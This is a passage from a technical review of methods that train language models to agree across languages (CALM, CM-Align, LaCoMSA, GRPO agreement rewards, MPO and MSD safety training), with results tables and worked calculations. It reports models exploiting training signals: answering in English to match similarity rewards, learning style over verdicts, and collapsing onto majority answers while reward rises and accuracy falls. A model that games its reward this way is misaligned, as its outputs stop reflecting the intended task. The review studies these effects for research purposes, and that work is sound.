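| Llama, before training | 58.2 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama, winning answers only | 59.8 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama, CALM | 61.5 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Mistral, before training | 43.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mistral, winning answers only | 44.1 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Mistral, CALM | 45.7 | 58.1 | 57.3 |

The MEDQA figures are averages over the original English and Chinese questions, and the X-CSQA accuracy figures are averages over all six languages. A third model, Self-RAG, which looks up documents before it answers, improved from 59.9 to 64.2 percent on MEDQA.

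Consistency here is the share of questions that a model answers the same way in every language of a group, averaged over the possible groups. It rose by 3.4 points in Llama and 6.8 in Mistral, slightly less than accuracy did. Better accuracy could explain most of the added consistency, because correct answers automatically match each other. That explanation would not apply to a moral dilemma with no answer key.

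Some of the improvement probably has little to do with knowledge. Mistral's English score on X-CSQA rose from 60.1 to 68.1 percent after training on commonsense questions, and to 70.8 percent after training only on medical ones. The larger gain more likely came from practice at explaining and then choosing an option than from anything Mistral learned about medicine.

The evidence on languages outside the training set is mixed. In the main results, Llama's Japanese accuracy on X-CSQA rose from 49.2 to 53.6 percent, even though CALM's training data included no Japanese. In another experiment, which added the training languages one at a time, Japanese accuracy ended at 44.0 percent, lower than before any training.

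Wang and colleagues limit the method to questions whose answers don't depend on culture, and they assume that the most popular answer is the most likely to be correct. Even on their exam questions, the vote was only slightly more accurate than the best single language. The machine dilemma meets the first condition, but it has no agreed answer, so the winning verdict is only the one the model gave most often. For a legal question with a stated jurisdiction, a lawyer's verdict can replace the vote.

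### A weaker result from a simpler vote

CALM did much less well in *Optimizing Language Models for Crosslingual Knowledge Consistency*, where Liu and colleagues compared it with DCO on 12 languages of the MMMLU knowledge exam. The table shows the changes, in points:

| Model | Consistency | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
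| Qwen3-14B | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

Liu and colleagues left Swahili and Yoruba out of this experiment, as they state in a footnote and an appendix. Near-random votes in those languages therefore can't explain the results, although Liu and colleagues suggest that such votes corrupted the majority answer.

Some of the remaining 12 languages may have added noise because the models are weaker in them. Llama3.1-8B, for example, answered only 35 percent of the Hindi questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. But the version of CALM that Liu and colleagues tested also seems to differ from the original. As they describe it, the model gives one answer per language, apparently an option letter without an explanation, and the majority answer becomes the preferred one wherever a language's answer differs from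 it. In the running example, counting one vote per language would select the opposite verdict from CALM's pooled vote. Without explanations, the model also has no reasoning to learn from.

In one sentence, the paper also identifies the preferred answers as the benchmark's correct ones, although it otherwise treats CALM as a method that needs no answer key. If the preferred answers came from the answer key, the majority vote did not matter.

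The comparison is a reason to doubt votes over bare option letters, even in languages that models handle fairly well. Low-resource languages may still make a vote less accurate, but to find out, researchers would have to run the vote with and without Swahili and Yoruba and compare how often the winning answer is correct.

### Choosing answers by their match with English

In *CM-Align*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoided translated answers by taking both halves of each pair from the model's own samples in the language of the prompt. They sampled 30 answers per language and used the English answer that agreed best with the other English ones as the reference. To measure agreement, they took a majority vote on the final number for mathematics, compared the programs for code, and compared embeddings for general requests.

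For each language, Zhang and colleagues labeled the answer closest to the English reference as preferred and the answer furthest from it as rejected. If all the answers agreed, they dropped the question because it gave no useful pair. They then trained with DPO and the extra term for the preferred answer. In the running example, the English reference would be one of the 18 "acceptable" answers. The Hindi pair would have one of the 8 "acceptable" Hindi answers as preferred and one of the other 12 as rejected.

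They trained on English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian and tested on those languages and several others. The table gives averages over all the tested languages:

| Model | Mathematics (% correct) | Code (% correct) | General requests (% win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.8 → 65.1 | 29.4 → 47.4 | 33.6 → 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0 → 60.7 | 46.5 → 59.0 | 26.2 → 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9 → 61.2 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 44.1 → 55.3 |

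The length-corrected win rate is against GPT-3.5-turbo. When Zhang and colleagues chose pairs at random, the mathematics averages changed by about one point or less, so the gains depended on how they selected the pairs and not just on DPO.

The quality of the reference also mattered. For Llama-3.2-3B, a randomly chosen English answer was correct on 81 percent of the mathematics questions, and the majority answer was correct on 91 percent. The final average was 62.0 percent with random references, 65.1 percent with majority references, and 65.8 percent with references guaranteed to be correct. On a moral question, choosing the most typical English answer would only ensure that the reference represents the model's English verdicts, and the procedure doesn't test whether those verdicts deserve copying.

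In another test, Zhang and colleagues chose mathematics pairs by comparing embeddings instead of final numbers, and the average fell to 57.8 percent, below the untrained model's 58.8. Two solutions can use nearly the same words but reach different numbers. Two answers to the confidentiality question can likewise mention the same promise, machine and colleague but give opposite verdicts. A team should therefore extract the verdicts and compare them directly.

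### Scoring answers from inside the model

Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, compared answers using the model's internal state. They found that in the middle layers of a Llama 3 8B model, answers to the same question cluster together even when written in different languages. They sampled ten answers per prompt and gave each non-English answer a score, r, equal to its average similarity to the English answers at the middle layer.

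On its own, r can reward an answer that ignores the user's language and comes back in English. Tran and colleagues therefore added a language factor from the last layer. It uses φ, the answer's similarity to typical text in the target language minus its similarity to typical English text. With their settings, the score is

$$\text{score} = r\,\sigma\big(0.5\,(\phi - r)\big)$$

For example, suppose a Hindi prompt produces an English answer with r = 0.85 and φ = −0.30, and a Hindi answer with r = 0.80 and φ = 0.30. The English answer has the higher similarity, but the Hindi answer has the higher full score (about 0.35 versus about 0.31), so it becomes the preferred answer in the pair.

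Tran and colleagues trained on general requests in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The average win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 12.3 to 18.8 percent after one round of training and to 19.1 percent after a second.

The clusters group answers by question, so opposite verdicts on a moral question, "acceptable" and "not acceptable", could fall in the same cluster. A team would have to check that r separates opposite verdicts before using it to choose pairs. Tran and colleagues also caution that this kind of similarity may miss meanings that depend on culture or context.

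### Transferring preferences from English

Implicit cross-lingual rewarding (ICR) starts from a model that has already been through DPO on English preferences. Comparing that model with its own earlier version gives a score for any answer:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The score is positive if English preference training made the answer more likely. Because the model can assign a probability to text in any language, the same formula can score Hindi answers without translating them. Suppose one Hindi answer has a log-probability of −42 before the English training and −40 after it, while another goes from −38 to −39. With β = 0.1, their scores are 0.2 and −0.1, so the first answer is preferred even though the second is still more probable. The program then pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trains the model on the pairs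 with DPO.

On the same test of general requests, Tran and colleagues report that ICR's score rose from 12.3 to 18.2 percent after two rounds, slightly behind LaCoMSA. They took the ICR figure from its developers' own paper, so they did not run the two methods side by side. On a second Llama model, the final scores were 22.0 for ICR and 22.1 for LaCoMSA.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that a model trained mainly on English can accurately score answers in other languages. Moral questions raise a further concern, because ICR transfers whatever preferences shaped the English rankings. If those rankings favoured answers that put preventing harm above keeping promises, the model would apply the same preference when answering in Hindi, and the team might never see it stated as a verdict.

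### What else a pair teaches

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so DPO can widen the gap between two answers by changing the probability of any token. Raising the probability of the Hindi verdict from 0.40 to 0.90 adds 2.6 to the difference inside the brackets, while raising the log-probability of each of 100 explanation tokens by 0.2 adds 20. A model could therefore satisfy most pairs by learning to write like the preferred answers, with little change in how it reaches a verdict.

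The clearest example is the version of LaCoMSA without the language factor. Before training, the model answered in the user's language 81 percent of the time. After two rounds of training on pairs chosen only for their similarity to English answers, that fell to 20 percent, and to 0.1 percent in Russian. Tran and colleagues wanted the pairs to teach meaning, but the easiest way for the model to match the English answers was to answer in English. With the language factor, the rate rose to 91 percent instead.

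LIDR has a model translate its English answers into other languages, then trains it to prefer those translations to its original answers in those languages. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, all three models ended up worse at mathematics than before training. On general requests, Llama-3.2-3B's win rate fell from 28 to 7 percent in Spanish and from 24 to 6 percent in French, while its English win rate rose. Zhang and colleagues blame translation errors and unnatural phrasing. But LIDR improved two of the three models on code, and Tran and colleagues list gains for it on general requests, so training on translated answers isn't always harmful, and the damage probably depends on how well the model translates.

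Length is also easy for the model to learn. If the Chinese explanations in a set of CALM pairs were as short as those in Li and colleagues' study, most of the preferred answers translated from English would be much longer than the rejected Chinese answers, and the model could learn to write more in Chinese whatever the verdict.

The reasoning in a preferred response can matter more than its verdict. When Wang and colleagues removed the pairs whose preferred answer was wrong, Llama's scores mostly fell a little, and none improved. In one commonsense question, a farmer could raise a good chicken but was not ready to "move up" to something else, and the model had to say what. The correct answer is a cow. The preferred answer was "rooster" and the rejected one "hen", but the preferred explanation at least recognized that "move up" meant something harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model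 learns from this better reading of the question. Llama's scores may also have fallen because fewer pairs were left. Mistral's English commonsense score, however, was five points higher without the wrong pairs.

*CM-Align* includes a similar case. A method called MAPO chooses answers that a translation model scores as close to the English ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, only 13 percent of MAPO's mathematics pairs combined a correct preferred answer with a wrong rejected one, compared with 89 percent of CM-Align's, yet accuracy rose to 60.0 percent with MAPO and 60.7 percent with CM-Align. For Llama-3.2-3B, the more accurate pairs had a clear advantage, with 65.1 percent for CM-Align and 60.2 percent for MAPO. So much of the gain can come from something other than the final answer, even on a task with one right number.

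For moral questions, this could change how a model argues. One of Farid and colleagues' models appealed to duty mainly in Hindi. Preference pairs that rank translated English answers above Hindi ones would train such a model to drop those appeals. Comparing only the final labels would show better agreement but not the change in argument.

### Pairs that isolate the verdict

The simplest control is to have the model answer immediately with a single letter for its verdict. The two answers in a pair then can't differ in translation, length or reasoning, so DPO can act only on the log-odds of the verdict. The team still has to shuffle which letter stands for which verdict, and the new verdicts may not carry over to answers with reasoning.

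When answers include explanations, a team can write two versions that differ only in their last few sentences. Both could say that the employee made a promise and that the colleague may get hurt. One would then conclude that the danger outweighs the promise, and the other that the employee should keep the promise until the manager has had a chance to respond. Attaching the opposite verdict to an unchanged argument would be worse, because the model would learn that conclusions needn't follow from reasons.

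If the model already gives both verdicts in a language, the team can build preference pairs from its own samples, without translation. In Hindi, for example, the team can pair the 8 "acceptable" answers with the 12 "not acceptable" ones, matching them by length and type of argument. If no sample in a language has the preferred verdict, the team can translate one that does from another language. It can also translate the rejected answer into another language and back, so that both answers show similar traces of translation.

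A placebo set would measure any remaining effect of style. It would pair translated answers with original ones, as in CALM, but both answers in a pair would give the same verdict. If a model trained on these pairs becomes almost as consistent as one trained on the real pairs, most of the improvement came from style. The random pairs in *CM-Align* served a similar purpose for mathematics, but they did not reproduce the differences in translation and length that a moral dataset would need to rule out as causes.

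## Reinforcement learning with agreement as the reward

Preference training uses pairs of answers collected in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains and a program scores each one, so the score can depend on how the model currently answers in every language. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) rewarded final answers that were common across a model's languages. The models became much better at school mathematics. The researchers left tasks without a checkable answer to future work. On a contested moral question, the same reward would push a nearly even split in the model's answers toward unanimity.

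### From one question to an update

The method has six steps:

1. Have the model translate an English question into the other training languages.
2. Sample 32 answers in each language, each with its reasoning.
3. Extract the final answers and convert them to a shared form, such as a number.
4. Count the final answers from all languages together. The share of each one is its target probability.
5. Reward every answer with the natural logarithm of its final answer's target probability.
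6. Update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others to the same prompt.

No step needs an answer key. Elhady and colleagues also tried targets computed from English alone and from each language separately.

In the earlier vote on the confidentiality question, 33 of the 60 sampled answers concluded "acceptable", so the target probability of that verdict is 0.55. Regardless of language or reasoning, an "acceptable" answer gets a reward of ln 0.55, or −0.60, and a "not acceptable" answer gets ln 0.45, or −0.80.

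GRPO converts these rewards into advantages. *LANG* (2026), which applies GRPO to multilingual reasoning, gives the usual formula for answer i:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the answers to one prompt in one language. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on the size of each change. Many teams add a reference penalty with weight β, but *LANG* omits it and describes leaving it out as common practice.

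### Results on mathematics

Elhady and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 English questions from GSM8K. Each of the 160 training steps used 32 questions in ten languages, or 10,240 sampled answers. The test was MGSM, 250 similar problems that human translators put into ten languages besides English. The table gives average accuracy over all 11 languages:

| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
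|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.1 | 40.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 | 59.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.2 | 76.9 | 21.7 |

The 14B model improved in every language, most of all in Russian, where accuracy rose from 44.0 to 88.4 percent. The 7B model got slightly worse in Swahili (19.8 to 17.6 percent), as did the 1.5B model in English (52.4 to 50.3 percent). Elhady and colleagues also list Telugu as a loss for the 1.5B model, but their results table shows a rise from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. With 250 problems per language, drops of about two points could be due to chance. However, *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of nine base models and 11 training languages, found that performance can fall severely in particular languages and tasks even when the average improves.

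Accuracy also improved in languages outside the training set. When Elhady and colleagues trained the 7B model only on Bengali, its accuracy rose by 23.8 points in Bengali and by an average of 15.6 points in the other languages. Training on Bengali and French raised accuracy in the remaining languages by 18.2 points. The 1.5B model gained only 4.0 to 6.2 points in languages it wasn't trained on.

The Bengali result suggests that agreement between languages does not explain the whole gain. With one training language, the combined target contains only that language's answers, so the reward cannot measure agreement with other languages. Yet the untrained languages improved by about as much as the average in the full experiment. Another method, S1, fine-tunes a model on English reasoning without an agreement reward. It brought the 14B model to 75.6 percent, only 1.3 points lower than with the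 agreement reward. The two methods are not equivalent, because S1's answers were longer and contained much of their reasoning in English. Still, a general improvement in reasoning or in giving final answers could explain much of the gain.

Self-translation did little harm here. Training on human translations instead improved the results by 2.6 points for the 1.5B model and 1.9 for the 7B model, and made no difference for the 14B model. A clumsy translation of a math word problem has the same answer if it preserves the numbers and their relations, but a clumsy translation of a moral question may change its meaning.

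### Why the reward does not preserve a split

Elhady and colleagues describe the reward as pushing each language to match the combined answer distribution, but a match is not where the reward is highest. Write p for the Hindi verdict distribution and q for a fixed target. The expected reward is

$$\sum_v p(v)\ln q(v) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) - H(p)$$

where H(p) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) is the entropy of the Hindi distribution. The first term on the right is an ordinary agreement penalty, reverse KL, which is best when Hindi matches the target. The second term penalizes uncertainty, and it shifts the optimum.

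If the model answers "acceptable" in Hindi with probability h, the expected reward with a target of 0.55 is −0.80 + 0.20h. It rises linearly from −0.72 at the original probability of 0.40 to −0.69 at the target of 0.55 and −0.60 when every answer is "acceptable". The reward is therefore highest when the model always gives the target's more probable verdict, even though the target gives that verdict only 55 percent of the time. Swapping p and q in the sum would give the cross-entropy used in ordinary training on labels, which is best when the two distributions match.

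### One GRPO step in Hindi

In the Hindi group, the 8 "acceptable" answers each get a reward of about −0.60 and the 12 "not acceptable" answers each get about −0.80. The mean is −0.718 and the standard deviation is 0.098, so each "acceptable" answer has an advantage of (−0.598 + 0.718)/0.098, or about +1.22. Each "not acceptable" answer has an advantage of about −0.82.

These values don't depend on how close the target is to an even split. If a share h of the answers earns d more than the rest, the standard deviation is d√(h(1 − h)), and the two advantages are

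$$A_{+} = \frac{(1-h)\,d}{d\sqrt{h(1-h)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-h}{h}}, \qquad A_{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}$$

The margin d cancels when GRPO computes the advantages. A target of 0.51 gives a margin of 0.04 and a target of 0.99 gives one of 4.6, but if 40 percent of the Hindi samples are "acceptable", both targets produce advantages of +1.22 and −0.82. GRPO therefore pushes the Hindi verdict equally hard whether the model's answers to a question are almost evenly split or nearly unanimous.

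In English, where 18 of the 20 answers are "acceptable", each of those 18 gets an advantage of +0.33 and each of the other two gets −3.00. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes this effect in majority-vote training, where the advantage of agreeing shrinks toward zero and the penalty for dissenting grows without limit as the majority grows.

The next table compares the average push on the Hindi log-odds of "acceptable" with the push from a forward KL agreement loss. All three columns use a fixed target of 0.55.

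| Hindi probability of "acceptable" | Forward KL loss | Agreement reward without the division | Agreement reward with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.49 |
| 0.55 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| 0.90 | −0.35 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.44 | +0.002 | +0.10 |

The loss stops moving the probability once it reaches the target and brings it back if it overshoots, while the reward keeps raising it. Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation slows this increase but doesn't change its direction.

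The reward also works poorly when the model's verdict in one language is strongly opposed to its verdict in the others. If the model gave "acceptable" a probability of only 0.01 in Hindi, a group of 32 samples would contain no "acceptable" answer 72 percent of the time. All 32 rewards would then be equal, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the Hindi samples for that question in that step.

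### From a small lead to unanimity

In the actual method, the target changes during training. Once the model favours "acceptable" more in Hindi and Swahili, the combined share rises above 0.55, and the next update starts from a larger lead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed this feedback in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* for a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to the most common answer and 0 to the rest. They proved that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer always keeps the majority and each update makes that answer more likely. The result is relevant here because, with two verdicts, GRPO computes the same advantages from the logarithmic reward as from the majority-vote reward.

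As in CALM's pooled vote, chance can decide which verdict wins. Even with 32 samples per language, "not acceptable" would be the majority verdict about 10 percent of the time, and GRPO would then train the model toward it at full strength. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers, with an outcome that stays random even when the steps are small. On a moral question, two training runs from the same model could end with opposite verdicts, each consistent across languages.

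Elhady and colleagues report that entropy fell steadily during training, as one would expect from this reward. They did use a reference penalty, but its weight was only 0.001. For a fixed reward r, the standard solution that He and colleagues use multiplies the reference model's probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>. With r = ln q(v), the optimum is

$$p^{*}(v) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,q(v)^{1/\beta}$$

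This is a product of distributions, as in DCO, but the exponent on the target is 1,000. The Hindi odds of "acceptable" would end at (2/3) × (0.55/0.45)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>87</sup> to one. GRPO's division enlarges the small reward differences but leaves the penalty unchanged, which makes the penalty relatively weaker still.

A short run may stop long before that point. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority votes as the reward. At first, it improved about as much as it did when rewarded for correct answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, in nearly every setting they tried, including different reference penalties. With the most stable settings they found, collapse came after about 1,000 steps. Elhady and colleagues trained for 160 steps, so their results may come from the early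 phase, although the models and data differ too much to be sure.

Small datasets avoided the loss of accuracy. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 training problems, but they did with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model still reached near-complete agreement on those problems. Another run used 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to all of them but improved on separate mathematics tests. Training on a small dataset can therefore preserve a model's general ability even when the model learns wrong verdicts on the training questions.

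For mathematics, moving from 55 to 100 percent is an improvement whenever the majority answer is correct, because the other 45 percent of answers are mistakes. When the majority is wrong, outside checks can help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the vote after checking answers with a tool. On the confidentiality question, however, the 45 percent may come from confusion in Hindi or from a reasonable view about promises, and no tool can check the final verdict.

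### Rewards that keep the split

A reward can preserve a split if it favours a verdict only while that verdict is below its target share. In the table, q is the verdict's target probability, fixed at 0.55, and p is its current share of the Hindi answers.

| Reward for a verdict | "Acceptable" in Hindi | "Not acceptable" in Hindi | Where the Hindi probability settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln q, the agreement reward | −0.60 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
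| ln q − ln p | +0.32 | −0.29 | 0.55 |
| q − p | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| q/p | 1.38 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The average of ln q − ln p is minus the reverse KL divergence, so this version removes only the part of the original reward that penalized uncertainty. It also lowers the English probability of "acceptable", because when that probability is 0.90, "acceptable" earns −0.49 in English and "not acceptable" earns +1.50.

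Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, tested a reward based on q − p using opinion surveys, which are closer to contested moral questions than mathematics is. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict how Americans with given backgrounds answered. The target was the share of people in a demographic group who chose each option, and a separate reward encouraged the model to predict each person's own answer. Adding the q − p reward to the individual-prediction reward reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers by 34.5 percent on familiar questions and 14.6 percent on new ones, while accuracy stayed within one point.

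That is good evidence that such a reward can limit collapse, but it didn't produce a close match to the target. On familiar questions, the divergence fell from 0.104 to 0.068, while direct training with a forward KL loss reached 0.0075. But the direct method was less accurate and captured less of the difference between demographic groups. Ma and colleagues tested one model on one survey dataset, and their targets came from people. A target averaged over a model's answers in different languages would preserve the split in those answers, which may have little to do with how divided people are.

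In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) divide each outcome's reward by its share of the samples. They show that an ideal model then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward. In a small grid task with several equally good end points, a model trained with ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one of them. With the new reward, the model recovered them all, and the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. A team applying this to verdicts would have to use the target probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45, as the original rewards, because the proof does not allow negative rewards such as the logarithms of those probabilities.

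GRPO's division is a problem even with these rewards. At the first Hindi step, all four rows of the table give the same advantages, +1.22 and −0.82, because "acceptable" gets the higher reward in each row. The last three rewards differ from the first only after the Hindi share passes 0.55, when the signs of their advantages reverse. The model would then tend to oscillate around the target. Without the division, the updates would shrink as the gap closed. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related problem in models trained to predict the probability of chance outcomes. GRPO made them highly overconfident, while two algorithms without this division left them well calibrated.

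For contested moral questions, the most promising design is therefore a divergence reward without the division. The target should again come from a frozen copy of the model. If the model only has to output a label, a forward KL loss is simpler and leads to the same result. The reward is more useful when the model has to reason before giving a verdict.

### Stronger penalties and bonuses for rare verdicts

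Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because no single value suits every language. In an idealized calculation with exact gradients and a target fixed at 0.55, GRPO drives the Hindi probability to 1 unless β is above about 1.3. A β of 3.3 would hold Hindi at 0.55, but the English probability would still go to 1, because it starts at 0.90 and needs a β above about 4.1 to stay below 1. No value of β would bring English down toward 0.55, since the reward pushes it up and the penalty only holds it near its starting point.

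Experiments with smaller increases are discouraging too. When *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised β to 0.04 in mathematics training, collapse came later, but accuracy was much lower than with its own method of varying the prompts. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence from the reference model in both directions. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the penalized reverse divergence, but the forward divergence stayed much larger, which suggests that the model had dropped some of the answers the reference model would give.

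A bonus for rare answers works better when it is added to the reward before GRPO's division than after it. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with majority votes on 128 mathematics problems. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95 percent of its samples. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66 to 79 percent of the problems they tracked had collapsed. Adding the bonus before the division cut this to 2 percent or less, while adding it after the division left it at 62 to 77 percent. Their analysis also indicates that raising the sampling temperature changes only the speed of collapse, and that a reference penalty of 0.001 is far too weak to prevent it.

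With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct for 71 percent of problems, compared with 56 percent without it. But a single answer was correct only 37 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without it. The bonus has a more serious drawback for contested verdicts, because its strength sets how far the leading verdict can rise. Questions with targets of 0.55 and 0.95 could end with similar splits, neither of which would match its target.

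### Leaving out nearly even questions

A team could also give no reward when the target is close to even, for example when no verdict reaches 70 percent. The confidentiality question would then produce no update, and English and Hindi would keep their probabilities of 0.90 and 0.40. This protects a possible moral disagreement but leaves the inconsistency in place. It also creates a sharp cutoff, because the reward would still push the answers to a question with a target of 0.71 toward unanimity.

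*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a gradual version, in which rewards grow as more samples agree. With only two verdicts, GRPO would cancel this scaling when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, because the advantages would be the same whatever the size of the gap between the two rewards, as long as the same verdict got the higher one. The team would have to scale the advantages after the division or skip the question.

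Skipping a question doesn't fully protect it either, because all questions share the model's parameters. If "acceptable" is the majority verdict on most of the training questions, training rewards a general tendency to answer "acceptable", which can spread to the questions the team left out. In a multiple-choice test by Hwang and Hwang, the answers to most questions collapsed onto the same letter. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tries to prevent this by updating the model only on its reasoning, not on its final answer. On a moral question, the model could still learn to write arguments that lead to the majority verdict.

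Balancing the winning verdicts across the training questions and shuffling the letters that label them would remove the simplest shared shortcut, but may not be enough. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) added a bonus for spreading answers evenly within each training batch. The bonus suppressed the drift toward one common answer, but the network then collapsed along another pattern shared across questions, and accuracy still suffered.

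## Evidence from refusal training and moral judgment

A brief literature search found no experiment that trained a model to give the same moral verdicts across languages. The search did not cover legal or political verdicts, so experiments on those may exist. The moral studies it found measure disagreement but do not try to reduce it. Li and colleagues, for example, present their method as a way to audit models and leave the response to model designers and regulators.

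Refusing harmful requests is the closest well-studied normative task to giving moral and legal verdicts. When a user asks for help with a crime, the model has to judge the request unacceptable, whatever the language. Models often do this in English but fail in other languages. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests. It failed to safely turn away 9 percent of them in English, 55 percent in Bengali and 57 percent in Swahili.

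In most of these test sets, "refuse" is the right verdict on every question, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Detecting this requires a separate test for excessive refusal. Moral dilemmas don't all have the same right answer, so the results below are only limited evidence about moral training.

### Matching the strength of a preference

Zhao and colleagues' method, multilingual reward-gap optimization (MPO), uses pairs of answers to a harmful request, one safe and one unsafe. The reward gap is the difference between their average log-probabilities per token:

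$$g = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\ln p(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\ln p(y_l \mid x)$$

Here y<sub>w</sub> is the safe answer, y<sub>l</sub> the unsafe one, and |y| the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers are often longer than refusals. On the 100 requests, Llama's average gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili, where it gave unsafe answers almost the same probability per token as refusals.

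MPO trains each other language ℓ toward the English gap:

$$\text{loss} = \left(c\,g_{\ell} - g_{E}^{\mathrm{ref}}\right)^2 + \left\| h_{E} - h_{E}^{\mathrm{ref}} \right\|^2$$

The English gap comes from the frozen reference model, and c is a scaling constant. The second term keeps h<sub>E</sub>, the model's internal state at the end of the English prompt, near its original value. With c at 1, a Swahili gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 give a first term of 2.34, which falls to zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.58. DPO, by contrast, would keep widening the Swahili gap as long as training continued.

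The loss doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose that on the confidentiality question the gap between an "acceptable" answer and a "not acceptable" one is 0.30 in English and −0.10 in Hindi. The first term is 0.16. If the team swaps the two answers, the gaps become −0.30 and 0.10, and the term is still 0.16. MPO would therefore run on moral questions without labels, and it would copy the English preference into Hindi.

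Zhao and colleagues trained on 100 pairs, machine-translated from English into six languages. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's failure rates on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests. ORPO, another preference method, was the strongest of the nine alternatives they tried. In the last three rows, the gap from another language replaces the English gap.

| Failure rate (%) | English | Swahili | Average of six languages |
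|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| MPO, English target | 2.2 | 10.8 | 5.5 |
| MPO, Arabic target | 7.0 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| MPO, Swahili target | 20.6 | 81.9 | 44.5 |
| MPO, Bengali target | 35.6 | 84.4 | 58.2 |

(The paper gives MPO's average as 5.98, but its six per-language figures average 5.5.) When Bengali was the target, the model became less safe in every language, including English. No benchmark would reveal this kind of damage on contested dilemmas.

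The English failure rate fell from 14.6 to 2.2 percent, although the second term was supposed to leave English unchanged. Part of the improvement must therefore be a general shift toward refusing, and only the rest can come from other languages catching up with English.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the English gap for each request with one fixed number. Using the average, 1.58, brought limited gains, while larger numbers improved safety but damaged the model's general abilities. The differences in the gap between requests therefore seem to carry useful information. This is encouraging for moral questions, where a model should hold some verdicts more firmly than others. Another result is a reason for caution about the general loss formula. When the researchers replaced the term on the internal state with a KL penalty, the average failure rate was 42.1 percent, worse than before training.

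### Learning from English reasoning

MPO still needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every training request. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, the researchers removed that requirement with a method they call MSD, which needs only the requests and their translations:

1. Give the model a harmful request in, say, Bengali. This is the student.
2. Give a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, the same Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
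3. Sample an answer from the student or from the teacher.
4. At each token of that answer, compare the two next-token distributions with reverse KL, and update the student.

This teacher's advantage comes from reading the request and reasoning about it in English. Unlike the teacher in COPSD, the method for mathematics, it has no reference solution.

The comparison gives some tokens more weight than others, because the first few words of a refusal decide much of what follows. The weight before normalization is

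$$w_t = \left(1 - \frac{H_t}{\ln 32}\right)\left(1 - p_S(y_t^{*})\right)$$

H<sub>t</sub> is the entropy of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens, and p<sub>S</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's most likely next token. If the first factor is 0.9 at the start of a refusal and the student gives that token a probability of only 0.2, the weight is 0.72. For a connecting word where the first factor is 0.7 and the student's probability is 0.9, the weight is 0.07. Measured differences were smaller than in these examples. In Qwen3-8B, tokens that GPT-4o marked as critical to safety had an average weight of 0.19, and the others had 0.11.

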